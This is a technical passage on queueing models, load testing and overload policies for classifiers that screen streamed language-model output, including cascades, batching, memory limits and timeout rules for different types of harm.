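When the slower stage came second, dependence between service times lengthened the wait at every utilisation tested. In this order, the first stage is idle more than half the time and no longer spaces the chunks out enough for the second. Cascades usually have this order, with a classifier that uses little compute first, but assuming independence causes an error of only 4% at 90% utilisation.

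The distribution of service times also matters. When Sandmann drew identical times from a uniform distribution instead of an exponential one, dependence began to shorten the wait at a utilisation between 30% and 40%, and at 90% the wait was a fifth of what it was with independent times. Very long checks have the opposite effect, because the slowest chunk so far can be extremely slow. Boxma and Deng (2000), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the tandem queueing system with identical service times*, derived a heavy-traffic limit for such heavy-tailed distributions.

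Real classifiers' service times won't be perfectly proportional. Sandmann approximated this by adding random noise to the second service time, which moved the break-even point for equally fast exponential stages to between 70% and 80%. But the noise also made the second stage's times more variable than in the independent comparison, so dependence accounts for only part of that shift.

More stages can make the light-load effect much larger. Wolff (1982), in *Tandem Queues with Dependent Service Times in Light Traffic*, found that the ratio between delays with dependent and independent service times can be very large in long chains as utilisation approaches zero. Delays are tiny at such low utilisation, so this rarely matters to someone reading the streamed output.

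An operator can measure the effect from a log of each chunk's arrival time and its service time at every stage. For single-server stages, a chunk's start time at the second stage is:

start = max(time it leaves the first stage, time the previous chunk leaves the second)

Running this recursion on the log gives the wait with the actual dependence between service times. Shuffling the second stage's service times among the chunks and running it again gives the wait expected if service times were independent. Sandmann's simulations used an equivalent recursion.

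### Slow calls that follow slow calls

Service times can also depend on each other within one stage. In the earlier invented example, a SentGuard call takes 27.5 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds for each token it reads. Each call rereads the answer so far, so the first takes 28.5 milliseconds and the hundredth takes 127.5. Prefix caching would remove most of this growth, but without it a few long answers can keep a stage slow for many seconds.

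Jacobs (1979), in *Heavy Traffic Results for Single Server Queues with Dependent (EARMA) Service*, and arrival times, extended Kingman's heavy-traffic result to correlated times. The wait still has a nearly exponential distribution when utilisation is close to 1, but its mean becomes:

mean wait ≈ (G + H − 2K) ÷ (2 × (mean gap − mean service time))

G is the variance of the gaps between arrivals plus twice the sum of the covariances between a gap and each later gap. H is the same quantity for service times. K is the sum of the covariances between a service time and all the gaps before and after it. If there are no correlations, G and H are the ordinary variances, K is zero, and the formula is Kingman's upper bound.

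Positive correlation among service times raises H and so lengthens the wait. Suppose arrivals are Poisson and service times are exponential, but the correlation between service times is 0.8 for consecutive calls, 0.64 for calls two apart, and so on. The covariances multiply H by (1 + 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 9. Near saturation, G and the uncorrelated H are equal, so the mean wait is (1 + 9) ÷ 2 = 5 times as long as in the M/M/1 model, even though the distributions of gaps and service times are the same.

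Positive correlation between gaps and service times reduces waiting, because the K term in G + H − 2K is subtracted. If slow calls tend to come with long gaps, the server has time for them. At the second of two identical stages, for example, the gap before each chunk equals the chunk's own service time while the first stage is busy, so G + H − 2K is zero. A screening layer that receives chunks directly from the generator is more likely to have the harmful kind of correlation, where slow calls arrive close together. Long answers bring more calls as well as slower ones, and the ServeGen traces showed that request length can vary with the short-term request rate.

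Fendick, Saksena and Whitt (1989), in *Dependence in packet queues*, studied a closely related problem. In their model, messages of several classes arrive as a Poisson process, each as a batch of packets of varying length. They concluded that engineers should consider correlations among the gaps between arrivals, among service times, and between the gaps and the service times. They also used the model to show the limits of queueing-analysis programs such as QNA.

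All three correlations can be combined in one measurement, the index of dispersion for work. It replaces the count of calls in a time window with the total server time those calls need. Whitt and You define it as the variance of that total, divided by its mean and by the mean service time. In heavy traffic, the mean backlog of a single server is then approximately:

mean backlog ≈ s × ρ ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ)) × long-run index for work

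If service times are independent of each other and of the arrivals, the index for work is just the index of dispersion for calls plus V, the squared coefficient of variation of the service times. Otherwise it has to come from data or from a model of the answers. When answers start as a Poisson process and X is the total server time that an answer's calls need:

long-run index for work = E[X²] ÷ (s × E[X])

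As an illustration, take answers with a geometric number of 10-token chunks and a mean of 16, and use the invented service times above. The average call then takes 43.5 milliseconds. V is only 0.13, because most calls read fairly short texts, so a histogram of service times would look harmless. But the index for work is 46:

| Source | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|
| Calls arrive in clusters | 31.0 |
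| Service times vary and are correlated with each other | 3.9 |
| Answers with more calls also have slower calls | 11.0 |
| Total | 46.0 |

An operator who allowed for clustered arrivals but assumed independent service times would get 31.1. At 90% utilisation, that gives one server a mean backlog of 6.1 seconds instead of 9.0. A generator with few slots would keep both figures lower. Most of the error comes from ignoring the link between the number of calls and their duration, which neither the arrival log nor the list of service times would show alone.

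If all answers had exactly 16 chunks, context growth would add nothing in the long run. Later calls would still be slower than earlier ones, but every answer would bring 576 milliseconds of work, and the positive and negative covariances would cancel. *Heavy-traffic analysis of the M^X/semi-Markov/1 queue* (2018) constructs another example, in which correlations between successive service times affect the mean queue at moderate load but not as utilisation approaches 1.

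Comparing only successive calls can therefore miss correlation between service times. With 20 answers in progress, successive calls usually belong to different answers, so their service times may look unrelated. The correlation shows up about 20 calls later, when the same answer sends its next chunk. Measuring total work over long windows captures correlations at every distance, and *Measurements and Approximations to Describe the Offered Traffic* (1989) notes that simple sample averages are enough if data is ample. *Using Robust Queueing to Expose the Impact of Dependence in Single-Server Queues* extends the method of finding the most important window length to cover dependent service times, so the same measurements can also give estimates at moderate load.

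In a large pool of servers, dependence between service times affects how many spare servers the stage needs. In *Infinite-server queues with batch arrivals and dependent service times*, Pang and Whitt analysed batches of arrivals with dependent service times within each batch. This dependence changes the variance of the number of busy servers but not the mean.

Suppose a system splits each finished answer into 16 pieces and sends them all at once to a stage with an offered load of 100 erlangs and enough servers that no piece waits. If the pieces arrived separately as a Poisson process, the number of busy servers would have a standard deviation of 10. Sending them in batches of 16 raises it to 29 if their service times are independent and exponential, and to 40 if all the pieces of an answer take the same time, because they then start and finish together. The square-root staffing rule sets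 spare capacity in proportion to the standard deviation, so the operator would need about 37% more spare servers with identical times than with independent ones.

### Batches instead of servers

A modern chip processes many calls together, so the time for one call depends on how many others run with it. The simplest model of this is a batch-service queue. Whenever the chip finishes a batch, it starts on all the waiting calls, up to some maximum, and returns their verdicts together.

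Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, use a formula for the time of one pass through a language model that also suits such batches:

time per pass = α + X × δ

X is the number of requests in the pass, δ is the extra time each request adds, and α is the time for work that doesn't depend on X, such as loading the model's weights from memory.

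Suppose α is 30 milliseconds and δ is 6 milliseconds, so a lone SentGuard call takes 36 milliseconds, as before. A batch of 16 takes 126 milliseconds, so the chip can handle 127 calls a second. Modeling the chip as one server with a 36-millisecond service time would give a limit of 28 calls a second, and modeling it as 16 such servers would give 444. Neither model describes the chip, because its service time changes with the load.

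The table shows approximate results for Poisson arrivals and no limit on batch size.

| Calls per second | Average batch | Time per batch | Mean sojourn time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very few | 1 | 36 ms | 36 ms |
| 80 | 4.6 | 58 ms | 96 ms |
| 100 | 7.5 | 75 ms | 125 ms |
| 120 | 12.9 | 107 ms | 178 ms |

A call that arrives during a batch waits for that batch to finish and then for its own. Delay rises more slowly than in a single-server queue because a longer queue makes batches larger and more efficient. If the average check has to finish while the generator writes the next chunk, this chip can handle about 100 calls, or 6.25 answers, a second.

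Utilisation also no longer shows how close the chip is to its limit. At 80 calls a second, a monitoring screen would show about 99% utilisation, but with very large batches the chip can handle up to 1 ÷ 0.006 ≈ 167 calls a second. Traffic could therefore double before the queue became unstable.

Calls in the same batch finish together, so one long text delays every verdict in its batch. *Markov Modelling Approach for Queues with Correlated Service Times* (2025) isolates the effect of finishing together in a model with two servers. In the most extreme case, the servers always finish at the same moment when both are busy. The average queue was then 2.98 times as long as with independent servers at 10% utilisation, 1.85 times at 50% and 1.55 times at 90%, although total capacity was the same. The two servers are only roughly analogous to two batch slots on one chip, because the model leaves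 out the efficiency gained from batching.

Serving software for language models usually uses continuous batching instead of fixed batches, so requests can join or leave after every pass through the model. Ramani and Tantawi model this as a queue whose service rate depends on the number of active requests, and they treat processing the prompt separately from generating the answer. They tested their queueing model on an Nvidia H100 chip with 224 combinations of text length and load. Its error was 5% to 8% for the average time between tokens and 14% to 16% for the time to first token.

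For a classifier that reads a long text and writes a one-token verdict, the relevant measure is the time to first token, so the larger errors apply. The tests don't cover this case directly, because their average outputs ranged from 64 to 4,096 tokens. The queueing model also assumes that the language model reads the text in one or more passes and produces the first token in a further pass. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (Nie, Si and Zhou, 2026) assumes instead that the first token appears as soon as the language model has read the text. The extra pass is negligible for a 500-token answer, but for a one-token verdict it doubles the number of passes if the text is read in one.

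Ramani and Tantawi's method for keeping the queueing model up to date is easier to apply to a classifier stage. Their controller regularly re-estimates α and the processing times per token from observed delays, then calculates how many copies of the language model are needed. In a test in which load rose fourfold, it missed a delay target in 7 of 127 control cycles. A method based only on throughput missed a target in 27 of 128 cycles but used fewer copies. For a classifier stage, the average text length could be one of the inputs. Because every request in the queueing model has the average length, the model would still not capture the effect of an occasional very long text.

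### When memory sets the limit

A chip can also run out of memory before it runs out of computing power. While a request is in progress, the chip stores intermediate results for every token that the model has read or written. Dong and Cao (2026), in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, measure a request's demand by adding up the tokens it holds in memory over all the passes that write its output. For a request that reads l tokens and writes o, the total is:

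l × o + o × (o + 1) ÷ 2

They prove that no scheduling method can keep the queue stable if the average demand that arrives per pass exceeds the chip's memory. Nie and colleagues derive a similar limit that also counts the memory in use while the model reads the prompt. They prove that the queue is stable just below their limit if each request is small compared with the memory. In experiments on real chips, their predictions were typically within 10%.

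Suppose a chip has room for 200,000 tokens (an invented figure) and a SentGuard call reads 1,085, including a 1,000-token preamble. If the model stops after a one-token verdict, the call needs room for 1,086 tokens, so memory would allow 184 new calls per pass. At 6 milliseconds each, those calls would take about 1.1 seconds, which is far too long for one pass, so the limit is computing power.

If the model instead writes the full 64 tokens of verdict and explanation, the demand on memory is 71,520, which is 66 times as much. Memory then allows 2.8 new calls per pass. Even if every pass took only the fixed 30 milliseconds, the chip could accept at most 93 calls a second, and the running example needs 160. Stopping the model after the verdict therefore frees memory as well as time.

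The other parts of these memory models fit a classifier less well. Nie and colleagues assume that every pass takes about the same time, which is reasonable when memory is nearly full. A one-token classifier rarely fills its memory, and its time per pass depends on how much text it reads. Dong and Cao mainly propose admitting requests at a controlled rate, so that their memory demands don't peak together as their answers grow, but a classifier's memory use hardly grows after it has read the text. The operator also avoids the difficulty of not knowing output lengths in advance, because each verdict is one token.

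Prefix caching brings the memory problem back because the classifier keeps an answer's stored text between calls for as long as the generator is writing. Fifty answers of 8,000 tokens each would occupy 400,000 tokens of memory, twice the capacity in the example. Once the cache is full, the software has to discard the stored text for some answers, and the next call for each of those answers must read everything again. Service times would then jump when traffic is heaviest, so measurements from quiet periods would badly underestimate the load.

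### Slow checks that hold up the generator

The formulas for open queues assume that slow verdicts don't affect the generator. But if the generator must pause for a verdict, the unfinished answer usually stays in the chip's memory. Mitzenmacher and Shahout (2025) explain in *Queueing, Predictions, and Large Language Models* that a request's memory can't be freed until the request is complete, unless the system interrupts it. The system can then delete the stored results and recompute them later, or move them to the host computer's memory and back, but both take time. For a pause of 36 milliseconds, keeping the answer in the chip's memory is probably better.

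The running example shows how much this reduces throughput when the generator pauses at each chunk and all 20 slots are always in use. If each SentGuard server handles one call at a time and service times are exponential, the system is a closed queueing network with an exact solution. Throughput losses are relative to the generator's limit of 10 answers a second.

| SentGuard servers | Answers per second | Generator capacity lost |
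|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.2 | 48% |
| 4 | 6.5 | 35% |
| 5 | 7.3 | 27% |
| 6 | 7.6 | 24% |
| Unlimited | 7.8 | 22% |

The last row is the limit from the bottleneck law for this release rule. Only a faster classifier, larger chunks, more generator slots or a different release rule would raise that limit.

The classifier's queue stays short even when requests are backing up at the generator. With five servers, the average call waits only 10 milliseconds because paused answers send no new chunks, whereas the M/M/c formula would predict 28 milliseconds at the same call rate. Meanwhile, if users request 10 answers a second, the generator's queue grows by 2.7 requests a second. An operator who saw a short classifier queue, a fully occupied generator and a rising time to first token might buy more generator chips, although shortening the checks would be cheaper.

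Holding while generating avoids the loss as long as checks keep up and the generator can start the next request once it has written the last chunk. But if longer texts raise the check time to a constant 150 milliseconds and the generator may get only one chunk ahead, the last verdict on each answer arrives after 0.125 + 16 × 0.15 ≈ 2.5 seconds instead of 2. If the answer occupies its slot until then, throughput falls from 10 answers a second to 7.9, even with enough servers that no check waits for another answer's checks. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's system checks the response after the agent has generated it. Such a system can free the slot before the check begins.

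Backpressure can also arise between two classifiers. If the second has no room for waiting chunks, a finished chunk blocks the first until the second is free. Both stages then move on only when the slower of their two current chunks is done. With exponential times and a mean of 36 milliseconds at each stage, this takes 54 milliseconds on average, and capacity falls from 27.8 chunks a second to 18.5. Whether a chunk needs the same time at both stages makes no difference here, because the two stages are always working on different chunks. But *Tandem Queues with Blocking* shows that, with enough buffer space, throughput is higher with identical service times than with independent ones. This is probably because the maximum rule from Boxma's case keeps the second queue short, so the buffer rarely fills.

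Finally, the classifier and the generator may run on the same chip. If the generator in the running example produces 10 answers a second using a whole chip, each answer takes 100 milliseconds of chip time. With the invented batch times above, SentGuard's 16 calls add 126 milliseconds in full batches. One shared chip could therefore deliver 1 ÷ 0.226 = 4.4 answers a second instead of 10.

Two shared chips could deliver 8.8 answers a second. Giving the generator one chip and SentGuard the other would yield only 7.9, because SentGuard would be the bottleneck and part of the generator's chip would sit unused. Sharing can increase capacity, but it makes the two models' speeds depend on each other. If a full batch of checks runs without interruption, all the answers on that chip stop for 126 milliseconds, long enough for the generator to have written 10 tokens of each. Splitting the classifier's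 reading into small pieces that run between the generator's steps, as chunked prefill does for long prompts, would replace this stop with a general slowdown. In both cases, classifier times measured on an otherwise idle chip would be too short to use in any of the formulas.

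## Load-testing the chain and deciding what happens under overload

Clustered calls and dependent service times can make the formulas wrong by a large factor. A load test measures the real delays by sending the system realistic traffic at rising rates until it can't keep up.

### Recording and replaying traffic

The test starts with a log of real traffic. For every classifier call, the operator records when the call reached the stage, when a server began work on it and when the verdict was ready. These times give the waiting time and the service time separately. The log should also identify the answer and the chunk, and include how many tokens the classifier read and how many of those came from its cache.

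Service times depend heavily on the setup. The model that Pal and colleagues chose for Uber's classifier had a median time of 95 milliseconds when they compared candidates, but 19 to 25 milliseconds in their later load test. The load test excluded application and network overhead, which may explain part of the difference. An operator who planned for 95 milliseconds instead of 25 would buy almost four times as many servers.

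Temperature and caching can also affect the results of a load test. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next token. In *Identifying and Mitigating Systemic Measurement Bias in Production LLM Inference Benchmarks*, Chandrasekar and Kramberger (2026) ran the same 1,000 requests at two temperatures. The model produced 6,767 tokens a second at temperature 0 and 5,573 at 0.7. A test at temperature 0 could therefore send chunks to the classifier about a fifth faster than real use would. Chandrasekar and Kramberger also found that prefix caching makes delays depend on request order. An operator who replays the same log several times should clear the classifier's cache between runs, or it will already hold every answer.

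The replay should start each answer at its recorded time and keep its chunks together, because shuffling the calls would remove the clusters that cause most of the waiting. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier cloud computing research that found simple artificial traffic misleadingly easier to serve than real traffic.

To raise the load, the operator can shorten the gaps between the starts of answers without changing the spacing of chunks within each answer. This imitates the same users asking more often. Adding a second, unrelated log imitates more users and gives smoother traffic.

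Chandrasekar and Kramberger recommend raising the arrival rate in steps from a low level until the system saturates, and plotting delay against throughput. For a classifier stage, the most useful plot shows the median and 99th-percentile sojourn times against utilisation. (For a chip that works in batches, the call rate is a better horizontal axis.) The M/M/1 model gives these values for one SentGuard server:

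| Utilisation | Median sojourn time | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 ms | 332 ms |
| 72% | 89 ms | 592 ms |
| 80% | 125 ms | 829 ms |
| 90% | 250 ms | 1,658 ms |

Each step of the load test must last long enough for slow swings in the queue to average out. In this model, measuring the mean number of calls present with a standard error of 10% takes about 4 minutes at 72% utilisation and 25 minutes at 90%. If calls arrive in clusters of 16, the test at 90% takes more than three hours. A simulation that uses the logged times can cover the same range in seconds, so the operator can run the live test at only a few points on the curve.

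### Test clients that wait for replies

Many test programs run closed tests, which simulate a fixed number of users who each send a request, wait for the reply and then send the next. In an open test, requests arrive on a schedule, regardless of how quickly the system responds.

A closed test hides queueing because a slow system receives fewer requests. Suppose four simulated users send calls to one SentGuard server, each sending a new call as soon as the last verdict arrives. The server runs at full capacity, completing 27.8 calls a second. Four calls are always present, so by Little's law the mean sojourn time is only 4 ÷ 27.8 = 0.144 seconds. If real calls arrived at random at the same average rate, the queue would have no stable length.

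Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, compared open and closed tests on a web server, the database of an online bookshop and a simulated auction site. At the same high load, mean response times could be ten or more times as long in the open tests as in the closed ones. Adding simulated users to the closed tests narrowed the gap slowly. When service times varied widely, even a closed test with 1,000 users gave much shorter delays than an open one. Variable service times also had much less effect in closed tests, so a closed test can understate the delays caused by a classifier's few very slow checks.

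Closed tests are still useful for finding the maximum throughput, though they are a poor way to find the delay at a given arrival rate. *LLMRunner* (2026) argues for closed tests on the grounds that real users wait for a reply, read it and then write the next message. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) runs one test at a fixed request rate and a closed one to show how the system behaves near saturation.

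Real users often fall between the open and closed models. Schroeder and colleagues describe a partly open system, in which people arrive independently, make several requests one after another, and then leave. It behaves much like an open system when visits average five requests or fewer, and much like a closed one when they average ten or more.

A generator that pauses for each verdict creates a similar pattern, in which each answer is a visit and its 16 chunks are the requests. If the generator keeps writing during checks, the next chunk arrives whether or not the classifier has returned its last verdict. The test should therefore start answers on schedule and send each chunk to the classifier according to the system's own release rule.

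The test client can also become a bottleneck. Chandrasekar and Kramberger tested several clients against a simulated server that added almost no delay. When they asked for 1,000 requests a second, two common single-process tools reached only 146 and 443. Such tools added between 8 milliseconds and 58 seconds of delay, compared with 0.63 milliseconds for the multi-process tool they propose. A token-level classifier in the running example would receive 1,600 calls a second, enough to cause this problem. An operator can check for it by replacing the classifier with a dummy that passes everything immediately. Any remaining delay comes from the client or the network.

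### Signs that screening is the bottleneck

If the generator keeps writing during checks, the clearest sign of overload is a growing queue at one classifier while the other stages' queues stay short. The delay between writing a chunk and releasing it also grows, unless the system releases text before checking it. In that case users notice nothing, so the operator has to monitor how old the text is when its verdict arrives.

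If the generator pauses at each chunk, the classifier's queue stays short even when screening is the bottleneck. The bottleneck shows up instead in the share of time that generator slots are held without writing, which is 48% in the running example with three SentGuard servers and 20 busy slots.

Adding generator slots helps show whether the classifier's capacity is limiting throughput. With three SentGuard servers, ten more slots would leave throughput at 5.2 answers a second, so the classifier's capacity is the limit. With five servers, the same ten slots would raise throughput from 7.3 to 8.6, while a sixth server would raise it only to 7.6. In that case the main constraint is how long each check takes, and more classifier servers would help little.

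The generator's time per token is a poor warning sign of overload. Chandrasekar and Kramberger note that it often stays fairly flat under heavy load while requests queue for much longer. They recommend dividing each request's total time, including time in the queue, by the number of tokens in the answer. In the running example, even with no calls waiting, this figure is 12.7 milliseconds per token when the generator keeps writing during checks and 16.1 when it pauses.

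### What Uber's load test shows

Pal and colleagues ran one of the few published load tests of a safety classifier, keeping a single chip less than 65% busy.

| Percentile | 5 calls per second | 50 calls per second |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 19 ms | 25 ms |
| 90th | 57 ms | 61 ms |
| 99th | 77 ms | 104 ms |

Uber aimed to keep 90th-percentile latency below 100 milliseconds, and the chip met that target easily. The 99th percentile exceeded 100 milliseconds at 30 calls a second.

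A curve this flat shows that the chip had spare capacity at every rate tested. This is partly because the classifier writes only one token and can reuse the fixed preamble that makes up most of its input. The system also rejects texts over 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach the chip.

The wide gap between the median and the 90th percentile at 5 calls a second probably comes from cache misses or differences between texts, since few calls would have been waiting at that rate.

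The test doesn't show where the chip saturates, because it stopped well before that point. Dividing 50 by 0.65 suggests a limit of at least 77 calls a second, but this assumes utilisation rises in proportion to load, which is often untrue for a chip that works in batches. Pal and colleagues also don't say whether the calls arrived evenly, at random or in bursts. Evenly spaced calls would produce a flatter curve than real traffic.

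Uber's system checks each response only once, so its calls don't cluster as chunked calls do. Checking in chunks would also make slow calls affect more answers. If each answer needed 16 such calls with independent latencies, 81% of answers would include at least one call slower than the 90th percentile, and 15% would include at least one slower than the 99th.

### Tracing the causes of wrong predictions

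When measured delays differ from the calculated ones, the size of the gap at different loads points to the cause.

| Measurement compared with prediction | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Slower even when the stage is almost idle | Network time, longer texts or an empty cache | Compare logged service times with the value in the formula |
| Close at low load, far slower near saturation | Clustered or bursty calls | Replay the same calls at Poisson times |
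| Median close, 99th percentile too high | A few very long texts, or one slow server | Sort the slowest calls by length and by server |
| Service times rise steadily with load | Larger batches, or a generator on the same chip | Compare service times with batch sizes |
| Service times jump at high load | The cache is full | Count the tokens that came from the cache |
| Throughput levels off too early | Slots held during checks, or work on calls that have already timed out | Log how long slots are held and which verdicts are used |
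| Faster than predicted under heavy load | A closed test, or a generator with few slots | Send answers on a fixed schedule |
| Delays change with the test machine | An overloaded client | Test against a dummy classifier |

The second row is the most dangerous, because a test at moderate load would miss it. Ramani and Tantawi warn that their model, which assumes Poisson arrivals, is too optimistic under bursty traffic, increasingly so as load approaches saturation. They argue that an operator can allow for this with a safety margin, since the direction of the error is known.

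Errors can also cancel out. A closed test shortens waits and clustering lengthens them, so the total may match the formula by accident. Checking waiting times and service times separately, at several loads, makes this easier to detect.

### Holding text or turning requests away

Even a well-planned stage will sometimes receive more work than it can handle. Starting more servers takes time, so the operator has to decide in advance what happens in the meantime.

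The simplest choice is to hold text until the verdict arrives. This keeps every check in place and works well for short bursts. If calls arrive at 110% of capacity for one minute, the stage falls 6 seconds behind. If the load then drops to 80%, the servers clear 0.2 seconds of backlog each second and catch up in 30 seconds. If the overload lasts an hour, the delay reaches 6 minutes and users give up.

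Turning some requests away keeps the delay short for everyone else. This is a form of load shedding, which AWS defines as temporarily and intentionally discarding work. Refusing a request before the generator starts is better than abandoning an answer halfway, because the work on an unfinished answer is wasted.

Little's law relates a limit on requests in progress to throughput and response time (slides published by USENIX, 2023). According to the same slides, too low a limit rejects requests while capacity goes unused. In the running example, seven SentGuard servers can keep up with 24 answers at once. If answers start as a Poisson process with an average of 20 in progress, a limit of 24 would turn away 6.6% of requests, by the Erlang B formula. An eighth server would allow a limit of 27 and cut rejections to 2.7%.

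A limit on the number of requests works badly if some requests need far more checking than others. O'Reilly's *Handling Overload* calls queries per second a poor measure of capacity for this reason. For a screening layer, a limit on the total server time expected for all answers in progress would be safer, especially if the classifier rereads long answers at every call.

### Larger chunks or a cheaper classifier

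The operator can also keep accepting requests but do less work on each. Doubling the chunk size from 10 to 20 tokens halves the load if each call takes the same time, but each chunk takes 250 milliseconds to write instead of 125. With one SentGuard server, the M/M/1 model gives these times until the first words appear:

| Utilisation with 10-token chunks | 10-token chunks | 20-token chunks |
|---|---|---|
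| 72% | 254 ms | 306 ms |
| 80% | 305 ms | 310 ms |
| 90% | 485 ms | 315 ms |

Switching to larger chunks therefore helps above about 80% utilisation but delays the first words below that level. If the classifier reads the whole prefix and several chunks of an answer are waiting, the software can check only the newest prefix, which contains the earlier ones. Chunks then grow when the stage falls behind and shrink when it recovers.

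Chunks can't grow without limit. Google Cloud lists a 10,000-token limit for several of its filters, including the one for prompt injection. If a longer text produces no match, the filter reports that it skipped the check. Software that blocks text only when the filter reports a match would release such text without a proper check.

A smaller classifier can take over during overload, but the operator should first measure both its speed and its accuracy. Among the models that Pal and colleagues compared, the one with 3 billion parameters had a median time of 81 milliseconds, only 15% less than the 30-billion-parameter model they chose. It approved 49% to 67% of legitimate requests, compared with 99% to 100% for the larger model. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were slower than the larger one, which uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Switching to any of these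 three models would have blocked many more legitimate Uber users.

In a cascade, the operator could instead raise the escalation threshold so that the more compute-intensive second classifier checks only the most suspicious text. This immediately reduces the second stage's load, but text that scores between the old and new thresholds no longer gets a second check.

### What a time limit costs

A time limit caps the delay for the reader. If no verdict arrives in time, the software either blocks the answer or releases the text unchecked.

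Some providers already release unchecked text when screening fails. If Azure's content filter is down or can't finish in time, Microsoft completes the request without filtering. The response still has the normal success code, so the application has to check the filter results for an error message to learn that filtering didn't happen. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a similar rule for when its screening service is temporarily unreachable or has an internal error. Google Cloud acknowledges that this can expose unscreened prompts and responses.

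Suppose each call to a single SentGuard server has a limit of 250 milliseconds, with Poisson arrivals and exponential service times. In the M/M/1 model, the share of calls that exceed the limit is e^(−250/W), where W is the mean sojourn time in milliseconds. This share is 14% at 72% utilisation and 50% at 90%.

These figures assume that the server keeps working on calls after they time out. Extra traffic can then reduce the number of verdicts that arrive in time. At 72% utilisation, 20 calls arrive each second and 17.1 get a verdict in time. At 90%, 25 arrive and only 12.5 get one in time. The number of timely verdicts peaks at about 74% utilisation. AWS describes the same kind of tipping point for services in general.

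Cancelling late calls frees capacity for others. Queueing theorists study this with the Erlang A model, which Conny Palm introduced by adding impatient callers to the M/M/c queue. Each caller has a random patience with an exponential distribution and hangs up if the wait exceeds it. If θ is the rate at which a waiting caller gives up, Little's law gives:

share of callers who give up = θ × mean wait

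The mean wait includes the waits of callers who hang up. A longer queue loses callers faster, so the model has a steady state at any load.

*The Palm/Erlang-A Queue, with Applications to Call Centers* (Mandelbaum and Zeltyn, 2005) shows how much a few departures can shorten the wait. In its example, 50 agents receive 48 calls a minute, each lasting a minute on average. Without hang-ups, the mean wait is 20.8 seconds. If callers are willing to wait two minutes on average before hanging up, 3.1% hang up and the mean wait drops to 3.7 seconds. Removing 3.1% of calls at random would cut it only to 8.8 seconds. Hang-ups shorten the wait more because they happen when the queue is long.

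For a single server with mean service time s, the Erlang A model multiplies the probability of finding j − 1 calls present by this factor to get the probability of finding j:

λ ÷ (1 ÷ s + (j − 1) × θ)

With an average patience of 250 milliseconds, SentGuard would lose 13.5% of calls at 72% utilisation and 18% at 90%, where utilisation means the offered load, including calls that later give up. A software time limit is the same for every call, whereas in the Erlang A model a third of calls would have a patience of less than 100 milliseconds.

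A fixed limit needs a slightly different calculation. Suppose the software cancels every call that reaches 250 milliseconds, whether it is waiting or already in service. If q is the value of e^(−250/W) from before, the share of late calls becomes:

(1 − ρ) × q ÷ (1 − ρ × q)

| Offered load in erlangs | Late calls without cancelling | Late calls with cancelling | Verdicts in time per second without cancelling | With cancelling |
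|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 14% | 4.5% | 17.1 | 19.1 |
| 0.90 | 50% | 9.1% | 12.5 | 22.7 |
| 0.95 | 71% | 11% | 7.7 | 23.6 |
| 1.20 | eventually all | 21% | eventually 0 | 26.3 |

Cancelling cuts the share of late calls by more than two thirds at 72% utilisation and by more than four fifths at 90%. At a load of 1.2 erlangs, at least one call in six must fail whatever the operator does, and the stage's failure rate is close to that minimum.

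Real results would probably be worse, because calls cluster. For answers of 16 chunks, the earlier estimate put the mean wait at a single server with 72% utilisation and no time limit at about 750 milliseconds, three times the limit used here. Late calls would also occur in groups, so several chunks in a row could go out unchecked.

The effect of cancelling a check depends on what the classifier reads. If each call rereads the whole prefix, a later call will cover the text that the cancelled check missed. The last check of an answer has no later call, so the operator should let it finish even after releasing the text. If the classifier reads each chunk separately, no later call covers the chunk whose check was cancelled. Finishing late checks then at least allows the application to withdraw harmful text.

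Refusing on timeout avoids unchecked text, but the chance of a refusal grows with each chunk of an answer. If 4.5% of calls were late, independently of each other, 52% of 16-chunk answers would have at least one late call. Without cancelling, 92% would. Clustering would concentrate the late calls in fewer answers, and each refusal would reduce the load, but a 250-millisecond limit would still end far too many harmless answers.

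A longer limit would prevent most of these refusals. At 72% utilisation, with a limit of about 950 milliseconds, fewer than one in 1,600 calls would be late, so at most 1% of answers would end in a refusal, even if every late call fell in a different answer. Most readers would prefer an occasional pause of just under a second to a broken answer.

Each classifier adds another chance of a timeout. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, mention latency and reliability problems when operators chain several checks. If three classifiers each missed their time limit for 1% of chunks, up to 3% of chunks would lack at least one verdict.

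### Choosing a rule for each type of harm

OpenAI recommends streaming before checks are complete only for low-risk applications where speed matters. The same distinction helps in deciding what to do when a classifier times out. Since a single application can face several types of harm, often each covered by a different classifier, the operator can set a separate timeout rule for each classifier. The table gives one reasonable set of rules.

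| Type of harm | If the verdict is late | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for serious violence, such as making weapons | Hold, then refuse | The user can copy the text before the application withdraws it |
| Personal data about other people | Hold, then refuse | Nobody can undo the disclosure |
| Commands that a program will carry out | Hold, then refuse | The program may act before a late verdict arrives |
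| Advice to someone at risk of self-harm | Hold briefly, then show a prepared message with sources of help | Harmful advice and sudden silence are both dangerous |
| Copyrighted text | Release a short passage, then hold | A few words do little damage, but a whole song may |
| Mild insults or off-topic remarks | Release and finish the check | The harm is small and the application can withdraw the text |

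Turning away new requests suits the first three types best, because it protects the checks on answers already in progress. But it can be the wrong choice for a service that people use in emergencies. Such a service could reserve capacity for urgent requests and turn away others first.

Larger chunks carry little risk if the system holds text until it passes, since the classifier still reads everything. If the system releases text before checking it, larger chunks are a poor choice for weapons instructions or personal data, because each verdict comes later. A classifier that uses less compute suits mild harms, because its extra mistakes matter less and text still reaches readers quickly. For severe harms, the operator should use one only if tests show that it misses no more harmful text than the usual classifier, even if it blocks more harmless text.

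Unchecked text is most common when traffic is heaviest, so a low monthly average can hide an hour in which most checks failed. If the operator allows release on timeout for any type of harm, the system should log every unchecked chunk. The classifier can then check those chunks when traffic falls to show how much harmful text got through.
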